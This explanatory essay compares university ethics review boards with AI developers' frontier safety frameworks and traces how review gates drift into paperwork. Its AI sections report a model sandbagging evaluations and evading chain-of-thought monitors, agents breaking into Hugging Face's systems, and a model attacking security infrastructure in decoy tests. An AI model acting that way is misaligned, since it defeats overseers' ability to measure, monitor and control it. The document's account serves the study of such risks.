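# How safety review gates turn into procedure, and how to keep them tied to evidence

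## What a safety review gate is and what it means for one to become procedure

A safety review gate is a point at which work stops until a reviewer judges that there is enough evidence about its risk. Universities and hospitals have long had one for experiments on people, where a committee must approve a study before the first volunteer enrols. AI companies began to build their own in 2023. Their staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and, depending on the results, add safeguards or hold the model back.

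Either kind of gate can become procedure, meaning that reviewers come to check whether people followed the steps, regardless of what the steps show about risk. Outsiders find this change hard to spot because the forms, meetings and signatures look the same before and after.

Every gate has four parts. The threshold sets how much risk is too much, either directly or through a stand-in such as a test score. The evidence is whatever the reviewers get to see, and it matters who supplies it. The decision rule sets who decides, by what vote, and which way the decision goes when the evidence is unclear. The consequence is what happens to the work, from a reworded consent form to a complete halt. One weak part can undermine the other three. For example, excellent tests are of little use if nothing happens after a bad result.

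### Ethics review of research

The committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere. Congress authorised the US system in 1974, after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers watched mostly poor African American men with syphilis for decades, hid the diagnosis from them and withheld penicillin. In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Sarah Babb describes how the boards work, drawing partly on her three-year term on one at Boston College.

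Federally funded research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) under the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies share. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a second, overlapping set of rules. Board members decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable given the likely benefits, and whether the subjects will know enough to consent. Most members are faculty volunteers who rely on their scholarly expertise, though experienced IRB office staff may also be voting members.

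A study takes one of three routes. Exempt research, which includes many surveys and interviews, needs only a finding that it fits one of the low-risk categories listed in the regulations. Expedited review is for minimal-risk studies, which a single experienced board member can approve. Everything else goes to the full board, which discusses it and votes at a meeting. Staff often make the exemption decision, as they did for the research behind Babb's book, and they help investigators revise riskier proposals before the board sees them. Most IRB decisions therefore never reach a board meeting. This division of labour took shape from the late 1990s onward.

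The US has about 2,300 review boards, run by some 1,800 organisations, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Most of the boards are at universities. Independent boards, which are not part of a research institution, reviewed 48 per cent of investigational drug research in 2021.

The threshold is a judgement about whether the risk is reasonable, and the evidence is mainly the investigator's own plan and consent form. The decision rule depends on the route. The consequence is that the study cannot start without approval.

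### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. If a model can do X, the developer commits to having safeguards Y in place before proceeding. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one capability that requires safeguards is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The required safeguards include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and security measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level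 needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Not all of these frameworks describe a gate. By METR's tally, eight contain both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. A ninth, Magic's, has thresholds and conditions for halting development. Cohere's has neither thresholds nor halting conditions.

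According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France still had not published a full safety framework by mid-2026. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since 1 January 2026, though each developer still writes its own.

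Meanwhile, companies have loosened the "then" half of the conditional. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI, explains that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 but kept its existing protections. The Future of Life Institute reports similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

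OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows a whole gate in operation. The threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. The evidence came from internal evaluations and expert judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. Under the decision rule it applied, that doubt was enough to act on. As a consequence, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent.

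After further tests settled the doubt, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, which its *Safety overview* (2026) lists.

### Where the comparison breaks down

IRBs and AI developers do quite different jobs, which limits what developers can learn from the IRB record. An IRB reviews many studies, each of which mainly puts its own participants at risk. Most of the possible harms are small, and in principle they could be counted across thousands of studies. An AI developer makes a few large release decisions a year, and the harms it fears most may happen once or never. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

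A clean record is weak evidence of safety at that scale. After twenty releases without a disaster, the chance of disaster could still be as high as nearly 14 per cent per release, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After two thousand studies without a death, the upper limit on the chance of a death is 0.15 per cent per study.

IRBs also review other people's projects. The separation is imperfect, since most boards belong to the university whose researchers apply to them and the for-profit boards depend on fees, but the members do not own the studies they review. AI developers mostly review their own products, and Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". OpenAI's leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed. Outsiders have begun to take part in evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first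 phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models and safeguards on site.

Competition complicates the AI case further. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. IRB members, by contrast, don't have to worry that rejecting a drug trial will make trials at other universities more dangerous.

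Unlike a research plan, a model might behave differently because it is under review. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

The IRB record is a poor guide to how often or how badly an AI gate will fail. It is more useful for understanding how reviewers behave when they seldom find out whether they were right, a problem IRB and AI reviewers share.

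### A working test for drift

A safety review gate has become procedure if no realistic finding about risk could change the decision, even if the possible findings imply very different levels of risk. A finding is realistic if the evidence admitted to the gate has a fair chance of producing it. The review may still be useful as a record, but it gives the decision-maker no information that could affect the decision.

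Applying the test means asking the people who run a gate, before their next review, what result would make them stop the work or attach new conditions. It also means checking that the planned tests could produce such a result, that the result would reach whoever decides, and that this person would still be free to act on it. They may not be free to act if the company has already promised customers a launch date.

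xAI's framework does poorly by this standard. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so a bad evaluation result doesn't require the company to do anything.

Astra's gate passes, since a finding delayed the work and changed the safeguards, but some of the delay would probably have happened without any threshold. Earlier that summer, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. Other work stopped because of what Astra itself might be able to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

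The test is how many studies change because of something a reviewer learned about their risks, not how many are refused. IRB staff rework proposals before the board meets, so a board that approves nearly everything may be the last step in a process that has already changed many of the proposals.

The opposite error is to credit a gate for reacting to paperwork. The regulations list eight standard elements of informed consent, and a board that returns an application because one is missing has changed its decision. That is a finding about safety if the missing element is the description of the risks, but probably not if it is a piece of standard wording. Federal auditors do little to encourage boards to make this distinction. Babb explains that auditors have no power to set ethical precedents, so they mainly check that a properly constituted board considered the required criteria and documented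 doing so.

### Three ways the evidence can be thin

A gate can pass the drift test and still do little good, because the findings that influence the reviewers' decisions may have little to do with harm.

The measure may not track the harm. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled a fresh set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had a reason to doubt the first score and the means to run another test, but reviewers will not always have both. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in any detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will determine whether a model has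 passed a threshold.

Or nobody may know whether the safeguard reduces the harm. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate alone is not enough to tell how many attacks the safeguard prevents. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's account monitoring may catch the attacker well before the eighth. But the monitoring is also uncertain. Some of it relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

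The remaining gap is that reviewers may get no outcome data after a review. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the FDA oversee IRBs. GAO found that the two agencies inspect boards for compliance but had not assessed how well IRB review protects subjects, partly because no validated measures exist and partly because IRBs are only one of several protections, so their own contribution is hard to isolate. GAO recommended that the agencies convene stakeholders to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate. The agencies took advice and held meetings in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

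AI developers do sometimes get outcome data from accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running and turned them into decoys, in which a model could attack the security infrastructure instead of solving the task. With production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a good test, but OpenAI's reviewers had it only because of the break-in.

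## How ethics review of research grew into a compliance system

The US system of ethics review began as a response to dangerous medical experiments. Federal officials then extended it to surveys, interviews and fieldwork, where they had little evidence of harm. From 1999, they shut down research at a series of universities, which made universities fear gaps in their records. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009), by the historian Zachary Schrag, traces the first part of this history through papers in the National Archives, and his book *Ethical Imperialism* continues it to 2009.

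### The first requirement, 1966

Federal spending on medical experiments grew quickly after the Second World War, with research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rising from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957. In 1963 a cancer researcher with NIH money injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital. He did not explain the experiment or ask for their consent, because he was satisfied that it was safe and thought the word "cancer" would upset them. Three years later the Harvard medical professor Henry Beecher included this experiment in a published catalogue of studies he considered unethical or questionable.

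NIH already had a remedy in place at its own research hospital, which since 1953 had required a committee to approve risky studies and patients to consent in writing. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, imposed a similar rule on outside researchers. The Public Health Service (PHS), NIH's parent agency, would fund their studies only if colleagues at their institution reviewed the work first.

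Strong evidence of wrongdoing in medicine lay behind this rule. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation that Stewart acted on, later said that he and his colleagues had certainly not meant it to cover surveys and questionnaires. But NIH's director, James Shannon, thought a behavioural scientist who asked an insecure person about sex caused more trouble than a scientist with a needle. The closest thing to evidence for his view was a 1965 congressional inquiry into invasions of privacy, whose chairman worried particularly about personality tests for federal employees and job applicants.

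In June 1966 NIH asked social scientists about the policy of prior review. They agreed that research could distress people or invade their privacy, but they had serious reservations about the policy. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported a fear that committees would become a rubber stamp. "Effective responsibility cannot be equated with a signature on a piece of paper," he wrote. Despite these reservations, the Public Health Service extended prior review to the behavioural and social sciences that December. In 1971 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which oversaw the Public Health Service, applied the requirement to all the research it sponsored.

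### Tuskegee and the law of 1974

Ethics review expanded again after the Tuskegee syphilis study became public in July 1972. The PHS itself had run the study, on 399 men, for forty years. The next year, Congress held hearings on medical abuses and attempts to modify the behaviour of prisoners and mental patients. Officials at the department worried that Congress would give oversight of human experiments to a new agency, so they rushed out formal regulations in May 1974, a few weeks before Congress passed the National Research Act. Charles McCarthy, an NIH official who later ran OPRR, the federal oversight office that preceded OHRP, conceded that the hurry had produced "a set of flawed regulations".

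One flaw was the scope. The act covered "biomedical and behavioral research", but the department's regulations could be read to cover social research too, even though the only social science the Senate had looked at was behavioural experiments. In 1973, Donald Chalkley of NIH had warned that one of the bills before Congress would put low-risk research in psychology, sociology and education through a system designed for hazardous experiments, and so reduce the attention given to serious problems in clinical research.

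### A definition without risk in it

The act also set up a temporary expert commission, best known for the Belmont Report of 1979. Boards still work from the report's principles. As Babb recounts, these ask researchers to minimise risks and weigh them against the benefits, ensure that people take part voluntarily and with full understanding, and select participants fairly.

In 1976 the commission also ordered a survey of 2,039 research projects, which collected some data on harm. Three projects reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone. Among the 729 behavioural projects, which ranged from psychology experiments to anthropological fieldwork, four reported harmful effects, or about one in 180. The projects may have missed or underreported some injuries, but even so, these numbers were not a strong reason to extend review to more kinds of research.

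The commission still proposed extending the rules to more research. The 1974 regulations applied to "subjects at risk", but the commission's proposed definitions of research and human subject did not mention risk. Research was a formal investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a human subject was anyone about whom a researcher obtains data through interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Under these definitions, a political scientist who interviews a mayor has a human subject, and so, on a broad reading, does a historian who records a veteran's memories. The commission's own staff sociologist pointed out that it was extending the rules to kinds of research it had not looked at.

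The same wording causes problems for hospitals. A ward that changes how its nurses insert catheters and then counts infections is managing its own care, but if the staff also plan to publish the results for other hospitals to use, they may be doing research on human subjects. Institutions were still debating what to do with such quality-improvement projects when the newsletter IRB Advisor published *Mission Creep* in 2006, almost thirty years after the commission finished its work.

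### The exemptions of 1981 and how they shrank

The department published draft regulations in 1979, after an argument between its lawyers and its health agencies. Peter Hamilton, the deputy general counsel, held that most surveys are harmless and that reviewing them all would distract boards from riskier studies. The health agencies replied that if a researcher let slip something such as a person's history of mental illness, the stigma could last for life. That danger is real, but according to Schrag, the agencies gave no example of a survey that had done such damage or of a board that had prevented it.

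Two academics led the opposition from outside. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, had been angry since 1975, when MIT's review board stopped a colleague from interviewing law-breaking opponents of school busing in Boston, reasoning that the interviews might be used against them. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, accepted that social research sometimes humiliates people but thought a free society has to put up with this, as it does with investigative journalism. He proposed that research on competent adults should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or withholding resources that people need or are used to.

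The department did not adopt Pattullo's formula, but in January 1981 it gave the critics much of what they wanted. An interview study now needed review only if the records identified the person, the answers could cause legal, financial or career damage if they got out, and the questions dealt with the person's own sensitive behaviour, such as drug use or sex. Even then, the requirement covered only research the department funded. Schrag thinks only a handful of projects a year would automatically have needed review.

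McCarthy, by then head of OPRR, had steered the regulations through a change of president by presenting them as a reduction in regulation. He said they would deregulate about 80 per cent of research, but Schrag concludes that McCarthy almost certainly invented that figure. McCarthy also argued that the shortage of documented abuses in social research showed that existing policy was working. He may have been right, but he offered no comparison with unreviewed research, so the shortage could equally mean that the policy was unnecessary.

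The exemptions soon shrank. Within months McCarthy's office was preparing to send universities a model "assurance", the document in which an institution promises the government that it will protect research subjects. The model encouraged universities to apply federal standards to unfunded research as well, and by 1985 Pattullo estimated that most had signed such an assurance. McCarthy then chaired an interagency committee that held no open meetings and set out to write one policy for all federal agencies. Its 1986 draft dropped the condition about sensitive behaviour without explanation. The final version, the Common Rule of 1991, added damage to "reputation" to the harms that make an interview subject to review.

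Suppose a sociologist interviews a cook about conditions in a restaurant kitchen and records the cook's name. Under the 1981 regulations, the study would have been exempt from review because the questions didn't concern the cook's own sensitive behavior, such as drug use. After 1991, it would have needed review because the answers could get the cook fired.

In 1995, some universities still let researchers decide whether their own studies were exempt from review. OPRR advised against this that year because its staff had the impression that some institutions were misreading the exemptions, but it presented no evidence that such mistakes were common. From then on, researchers generally had to apply to the board or its office for confirmation that a study was exempt.

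### The federal shutdowns

For most of this period, hardly anyone enforced the rules in detail. Babb calls the years up to the late 1990s an era of "approximate compliance", in which faculty volunteers took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. The federal offices that oversaw them had few resources and limited authority.

This changed in 1999. In March, OPRR terminated the research contract of the veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles, which had failed for six years to correct problems in its oversight of clinical research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*. Duke University Medical Center had much less warning. OPRR found 20 deficiencies there during a visit in December 1998 and suspended the centre's human research the following May.

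The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) lists some of the inspectors' findings. Meetings lacked a quorum, record-keeping was inconsistent, and the number of members voting varied from one protocol to the next. Duke could not show that it had followed the required steps for research on children. Its director of grants and contracts, whose job was to bring in research money, served on the board. Duke promised better training and records, a second board and a full-time administrator, according to Duke Health's announcement. OPRR lifted the suspension after four days.

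Some researchers complained that the action was heavy-handed. *A suitable case for treatment*, a 1999 editorial in *Nature*, conceded that the lapses were procedural but still called the action salutary. That judgment was reasonable, because a board without a quorum may lack the one member who understands the drug, and a grants director has an obvious reason to want studies approved.

The Duke ban alarmed other institutions. *Preserving Public Trust* (Institute of Medicine, 2001) reports that within a year OPRR and the FDA had halted some or all clinical research at seven more centres. Black, in *Research and Human Subjects*, names Virginia Commonwealth University, the University of Alabama at Birmingham and Rush Presbyterian in Chicago among the institutions that temporarily lost their authority. Emory University changed its procedures without waiting for an inspector, and Stanford at least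 checked its record-keeping, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Duke research ban echoes around US* (1999). Duke, meanwhile, began re-reviewing 274 protocols.

The suspension at Johns Hopkins in July 2001 had a different origin, the death of a volunteer. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium for a study of the causes of asthma and died about a month later, on 2 June. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) sent investigators and reported in a letter to the university that neither the researchers nor the board had found published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which were available through routine database searches and in recent textbooks. It also found that the board did not know the chemical's label restricted it to laboratory use. The first volunteer had suffered eight days of coughing, breathlessness and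 reduced lung function, but the researchers gave the chemical to others before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board.

The investigators also found that Hopkins' boards never discussed most new protocols at a meeting. Minutes did not yet exist for 18 of the medical school's last 21 board meetings. OHRP praised the members' dedication and suspected that two boards could not handle so much research.

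The suspension at Johns Hopkins affected 2,400 experiments and 15,000 patients and volunteers, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. The university called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous" in a statement quoted by News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*, but had a corrective plan within days. Non-invasive studies such as surveys and ultrasounds resumed, while riskier ones had to wait for a new review (PBS, 2001).

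The Hopkins case is the best evidence in this history that loose review by volunteers could miss a danger that was easy to find. Someone on the board needed to search the literature. But most of the 31 numbered points in OHRP's letter concern meetings, minutes, consent wording and required findings. Another university could copy those corrections far more easily than good judgement about an unfamiliar chemical.

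### From weighing risk to documenting it

Regulators had punished institutions without fully defining what compliance meant. In January 2000, Duke's leaders complained in writing that well-meaning people could interpret the regulations differently, and asked the government to approve boards' procedures in advance, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Medical Center officials push federal oversight agency* (2000). Babb argues that universities responded to the uncertainty by adopting the most conservative reading of every rule, which she calls "hypercompliance", and by hiring specialists.

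OHRP had 22 employees when Babb visited, and it usually audited a board only after learning of a problem, so any given board was unlikely to be audited. But a bad audit could stop every federally funded study on campus. Since auditors mainly check procedure, a university that fears an audit will put its effort into its records.

Babb compares IRBs with the offices that handle equal-opportunity law in American companies. Courts judge those offices through lawsuits and reward recognisable gestures of good faith. Lawsuits over IRBs are rare, but auditors expect proof that a board followed every required step for every decision. Faculty volunteers are not good at producing such proof. Before the late 1990s, a typical board had an unpaid chair and one clerk. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of the field worked in offices with three or more full-time staff. These administrators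 took over many routine decisions.

Babb sees benefits in the new offices. Full-time staff learn the rules properly, and from the mid-2000s they made review faster, because hypercompliance had become an unacceptable obstacle to biomedical research. She also reports problems, including friction over administrators' influence on study design and "goal displacement", in which following the procedure replaces the purpose behind it.

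To explain how social scientists came under this system, Schrag stresses the changes of 1991 and 1995, while Babb points to local reinterpretation of existing rules during the crackdown. The accounts fit together reasonably well. Officials had narrowed the exemptions before the crackdown, and fear of losing federal money gave universities a reason to read the remaining exemptions as narrowly as they could.

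### The Illinois White Paper

In 2005 a group at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign published what became known as the Illinois White Paper. Many of the group's members had served on the university's ethics review board, and their chair, C. K. Gunsalus, had been the board's executive secretary. According to IRB Advisor, the paper identifies two connected problems: boards had come to care too much about documentation, and they had spread into fields they were not equipped to judge, which the group called "mission creep".

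The group blamed the spread partly on federal authorities, who had defined "research", "risk" and "harm" so poorly that boards had to supply their own definitions, often without expertise in the field concerned. It also blamed fear that an approved study might lead to a shutdown by the government or a lawsuit. The group noted that the lapses federal auditors cited most often were poor or missing operating procedures and poor minutes. Gunsalus wanted someone to ask, "Yes, we have pristine files, do we have ethical research?"

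The board decisions it cites are hard to defend. One board required an anthropologist to get written consent from members of an illiterate tribe. Another wanted to review a study of Ronald Reagan's recorded speeches, held in his presidential library, because Reagan was still alive. Like Chalkley in 1973, the group worried mainly that such cases took time that boards needed for biomedical research. It proposed removing fields such as oral history and journalism from IRB review altogether.

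Jeffrey Cohen, a consultant to review boards, objected that low risk is no reason to skip review. He said boards also check that researchers respect persons and don't exploit particular groups, and that researchers are poor judges of the risks in their own work. A researcher can wrong people without injuring them, most obviously by deceiving them. But Pattullo's formula would have kept deception under review while exempting ordinary interviews, so Cohen's point does not require boards to review all research. Cohen thought a light check would often be enough.

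The American Association of University Professors had already complained in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* that boards too often applied clinical standards to social science. Little had changed five years after the White Paper, when *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* quoted Schrag's estimate that fewer than a dozen institutions had removed or limited review of oral history, though these included Columbia, Princeton and the University of Michigan. Joan Sieber, who edited a journal of research on research ethics, said administrators hesitated because they do not have tenure and would be the first to be fired if a study went wrong.

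Universities could reduce their federal obligations without a new federal rule by limiting the assurance. If a university had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research, a missed step in an unfunded student survey breached a federal commitment. Some institutions therefore limited the promise to federally funded studies. They could still review other research under simpler rules of their own, and the White Paper encouraged this kind of flexibility. The drawback is that a person's protection may then depend on who pays for the study.

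### Attempts to cut back

Federal agencies began reviewing the Common Rule in 2011. Their 2015 proposal pleased many critics. Social Science Space (2015), a website for social researchers, welcomed it as a big step forward, partly because it would let more people judge risks for themselves, including prisoners and people with cognitive disabilities. The agencies published the final version in January 2017, at the very end of the Obama presidency. Social Science Space's *Common Rule Reform* (2017) called it "a botched job".

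The revision, which took general effect in January 2019, removed some work. Oral history, journalism and biography no longer count as research when they focus on the particular people they describe. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults can be exempt. So can interviews that record sensitive and identifiable information, provided that a board member checks the privacy protections. Most minimal-risk studies no longer need annual review. These changes reverse much of what happened in 1991 but much less of what happened in 1995, since universities still commonly let an office decide whether a study is exempt. Babb judges that the revision largely kept the old system of delegating federal oversight to local offices, and boards still work that way in 2026.

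In the other large reform, NIH policy and the revised Common Rule began requiring a single board to review most federally funded multisite studies in the US. Before that, each site's board reviewed the same protocol. The AAUP describes a study of substance abuse treatment that needed nine approvals, which took nearly eighteen months. Every board wanted changes to the wording of the forms, and all the others then had to approve each change. The researchers said the protocol itself came out substantially the same.

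It is harder to say whether this change has made review faster without weakening it, because many of the boards have been unwilling to be studied. Between 2015 and 2017, as the change was coming in, researchers asked 49 single boards for interviews or permission to watch their meetings. Nine of the 11 academic boards, four of the eight government boards and seven of the 30 commercial boards took part in some way. The four largest commercial boards, which were already reviewing a large share of multisite trials, all refused. At several commercial boards, the administrators were interested but the owners refused because they saw no business advantage in taking part.

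## What ethics review is known to have prevented and cost

Nobody knows how much harm ethics review prevents. For decades researchers have counted board members, forms and days to approval, but they have rarely examined what happened to study participants. The costs are better documented, though mostly for single projects, and nobody has a sound estimate of the total.

### The missing evidence of benefit

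*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American review boards. Most of the studies measured who sat on the boards, how long reviews took, what they cost and how much boards disagreed about the same protocol. None measured whether board review made participants safer.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) searched more widely and found 198 studies from around the world. Of these, 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. One study counted the sheets of A4 paper a committee used. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a way others could measure. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of ethics review, randomised or otherwise.

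More studies of review boards' staffing, review times or consistency will not help much. Resnik (2015) points out in *Some Reflections on Evaluating Institutional Review Board Effectiveness* that such studies cannot measure effectiveness unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. He suggests randomised trials, or studies that follow groups of projects over time.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the 1976 federal survey, about one behavioural project in 180 reported harmful effects. If a better form of review halved that rate, a trial would need more than 8,000 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Harm is more common in clinical research, so a trial there could be smaller, but many of the patients are already ill and most of what goes wrong is unrelated to the review. Where federal rules require review, researchers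 can't leave half of the projects unreviewed, but they could compare two kinds of review.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of reviews. Half of the reviews left out the comparison of risks with benefits that the Common Rule requires. Of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent did not address ways to reduce that risk.

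These figures may make the boards look more careless than they were. A staff member or an assigned reviewer may have settled a question before the meeting, and members have little reason to discuss a point that nobody disputes. Still, a board that rewrites nearly every consent form but discusses the risks only half the time is putting much of its visible effort into the form. Counting the changes doesn't show whether the rewritten forms helped anyone decide whether to take part.

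### What boards measure instead

In *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (2024), Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, treats review boards as an example of how policymakers often respond to a scandal: they adopt a plausible fix and collect data later, if at all. She contrasts this with medicine, where doctors are supposed to test a treatment and then keep or drop it according to the results.

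For *"We Measure What We Can Measure"* (2022), Lynch and colleagues interviewed people who knew the boards well. The boards were meant to protect participants, but the interviewees had no good way to measure protection, so boards relied on things they could count, such as how quickly they worked and how well they complied with the regulations. Lynch had earlier helped to analyse ten instruments for rating boards, which Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes as the first systematic analysis of its kind.

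The 2022 paper also defines a high-quality board as one whose members are well trained, have the right expertise and "carefully deliberate on the ethics and regulatory compliance" of research, without imposing needless burdens. The federal advisory committee on human research protections, SACHRP (2023), adopted this definition when OHRP asked it how to measure effectiveness. But nobody can tell from a form whether members deliberated carefully, and the committee conceded that the available measures were proxies. An agency can record and test members' training, for example, but well-trained members may still have too many protocols to review properly.

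OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) records a federal webinar in October 2024 at which several of these proxies came up. Penn State's review office had shortened its own turnaround time, then found that researchers were taking longer with their part. The main accrediting body presented a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents said accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But all the respondents were administrators at accredited organisations, and only 103 of the 253 people surveyed replied. Accreditation takes a lot of money and work, so administrators who have been through it have some reason to believe it was worthwhile.

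Luke Gelinas, who chairs boards at the commercial company Advarra, told the webinar that counting injuries instead could mislead, because a careless board may be lucky and a careful one may approve a study in which people are hurt by something it could not have foreseen. He proposed asking whether the board, given the information it had, was justified in concluding that researchers had minimised the risks and that the remaining risks were reasonable. This is fairer to the board, but whoever makes the second judgement may share the first board's blind spots.

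Disagreement between boards isn't a clean measure either. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed three boards, found that they relied on their own past decisions, much as courts follow precedent. Two boards may therefore treat the same protocol differently while each is consistent with its own history, though that consistency doesn't protect participants if the earlier decisions were bad.

Relias Media's *Researcher: Measure the Quality and Efficacy of IRBs* argues for collecting performance data because high-quality boards probably protect people better, even though nobody can yet measure the quality of a review. It adds that data from before and after the revised Common Rule took effect in 2019 would help to judge the revision. This is sensible, but a fall in approval times after 2019 would be evidence only that the new rule saved time, not that participants were just as safe.

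### What federal inspectors check

Federal inspectors reach relatively few boards. GAO counted 1,599 FDA inspections from fiscal year 2010 through 2021, about 133 a year. Each year they covered roughly 13 per cent of the organisations the FDA oversees. OHRP completed 88 inspections, about seven a year, and annually reached less than 1 per cent of the organisations it oversees. It had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance.

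OHRP inspects in more depth than the FDA. FDA inspectors look at up to three protocols, along with minutes, membership lists and written procedures. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten people, who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings.

The FDA found nothing that called for regulatory action in 96 per cent of its inspections. When it did send a board a warning or impose restrictions, the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which the Illinois White Paper had noted in 2005. In 52 per cent of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the board had broken the rules, but it completed only 29 such inspections in twelve years. Some of its findings were substantive, such as that boards had approved research without enough information about the risks.

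Penalties became rare after the shutdowns around 2000. Over the twelve years, the FDA restricted the work of eight boards and OHRP restricted none.

GAO also found that the agencies were using partly unreliable data to choose which boards to inspect. They consider how many protocols each board reviews, but 96 organisations had reported identical numbers for every board they ran. One organisation with eight boards had entered the combined total for each one.

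Federal officials can judge substance, as they did with SUPPORT, a trial that assigned premature infants to higher or lower oxygen levels within the accepted range. The infants on lower oxygen developed a potentially blinding eye disorder less often but died more often, and paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. In 2013 OHRP concluded that consent forms at the lead site had not described the foreseeable risks, including the risk of death. It then suspended its enforcement while it wrote guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk. It published a draft in 2014 but had not finished the guidance by January 2023.

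Since GAO's report, the FDA has made the clearest progress. The FDA found that independent boards made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection, despite overseeing a large share of clinical research. According to GAO, it now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, which should direct more inspections to the boards that oversee many of the participants.

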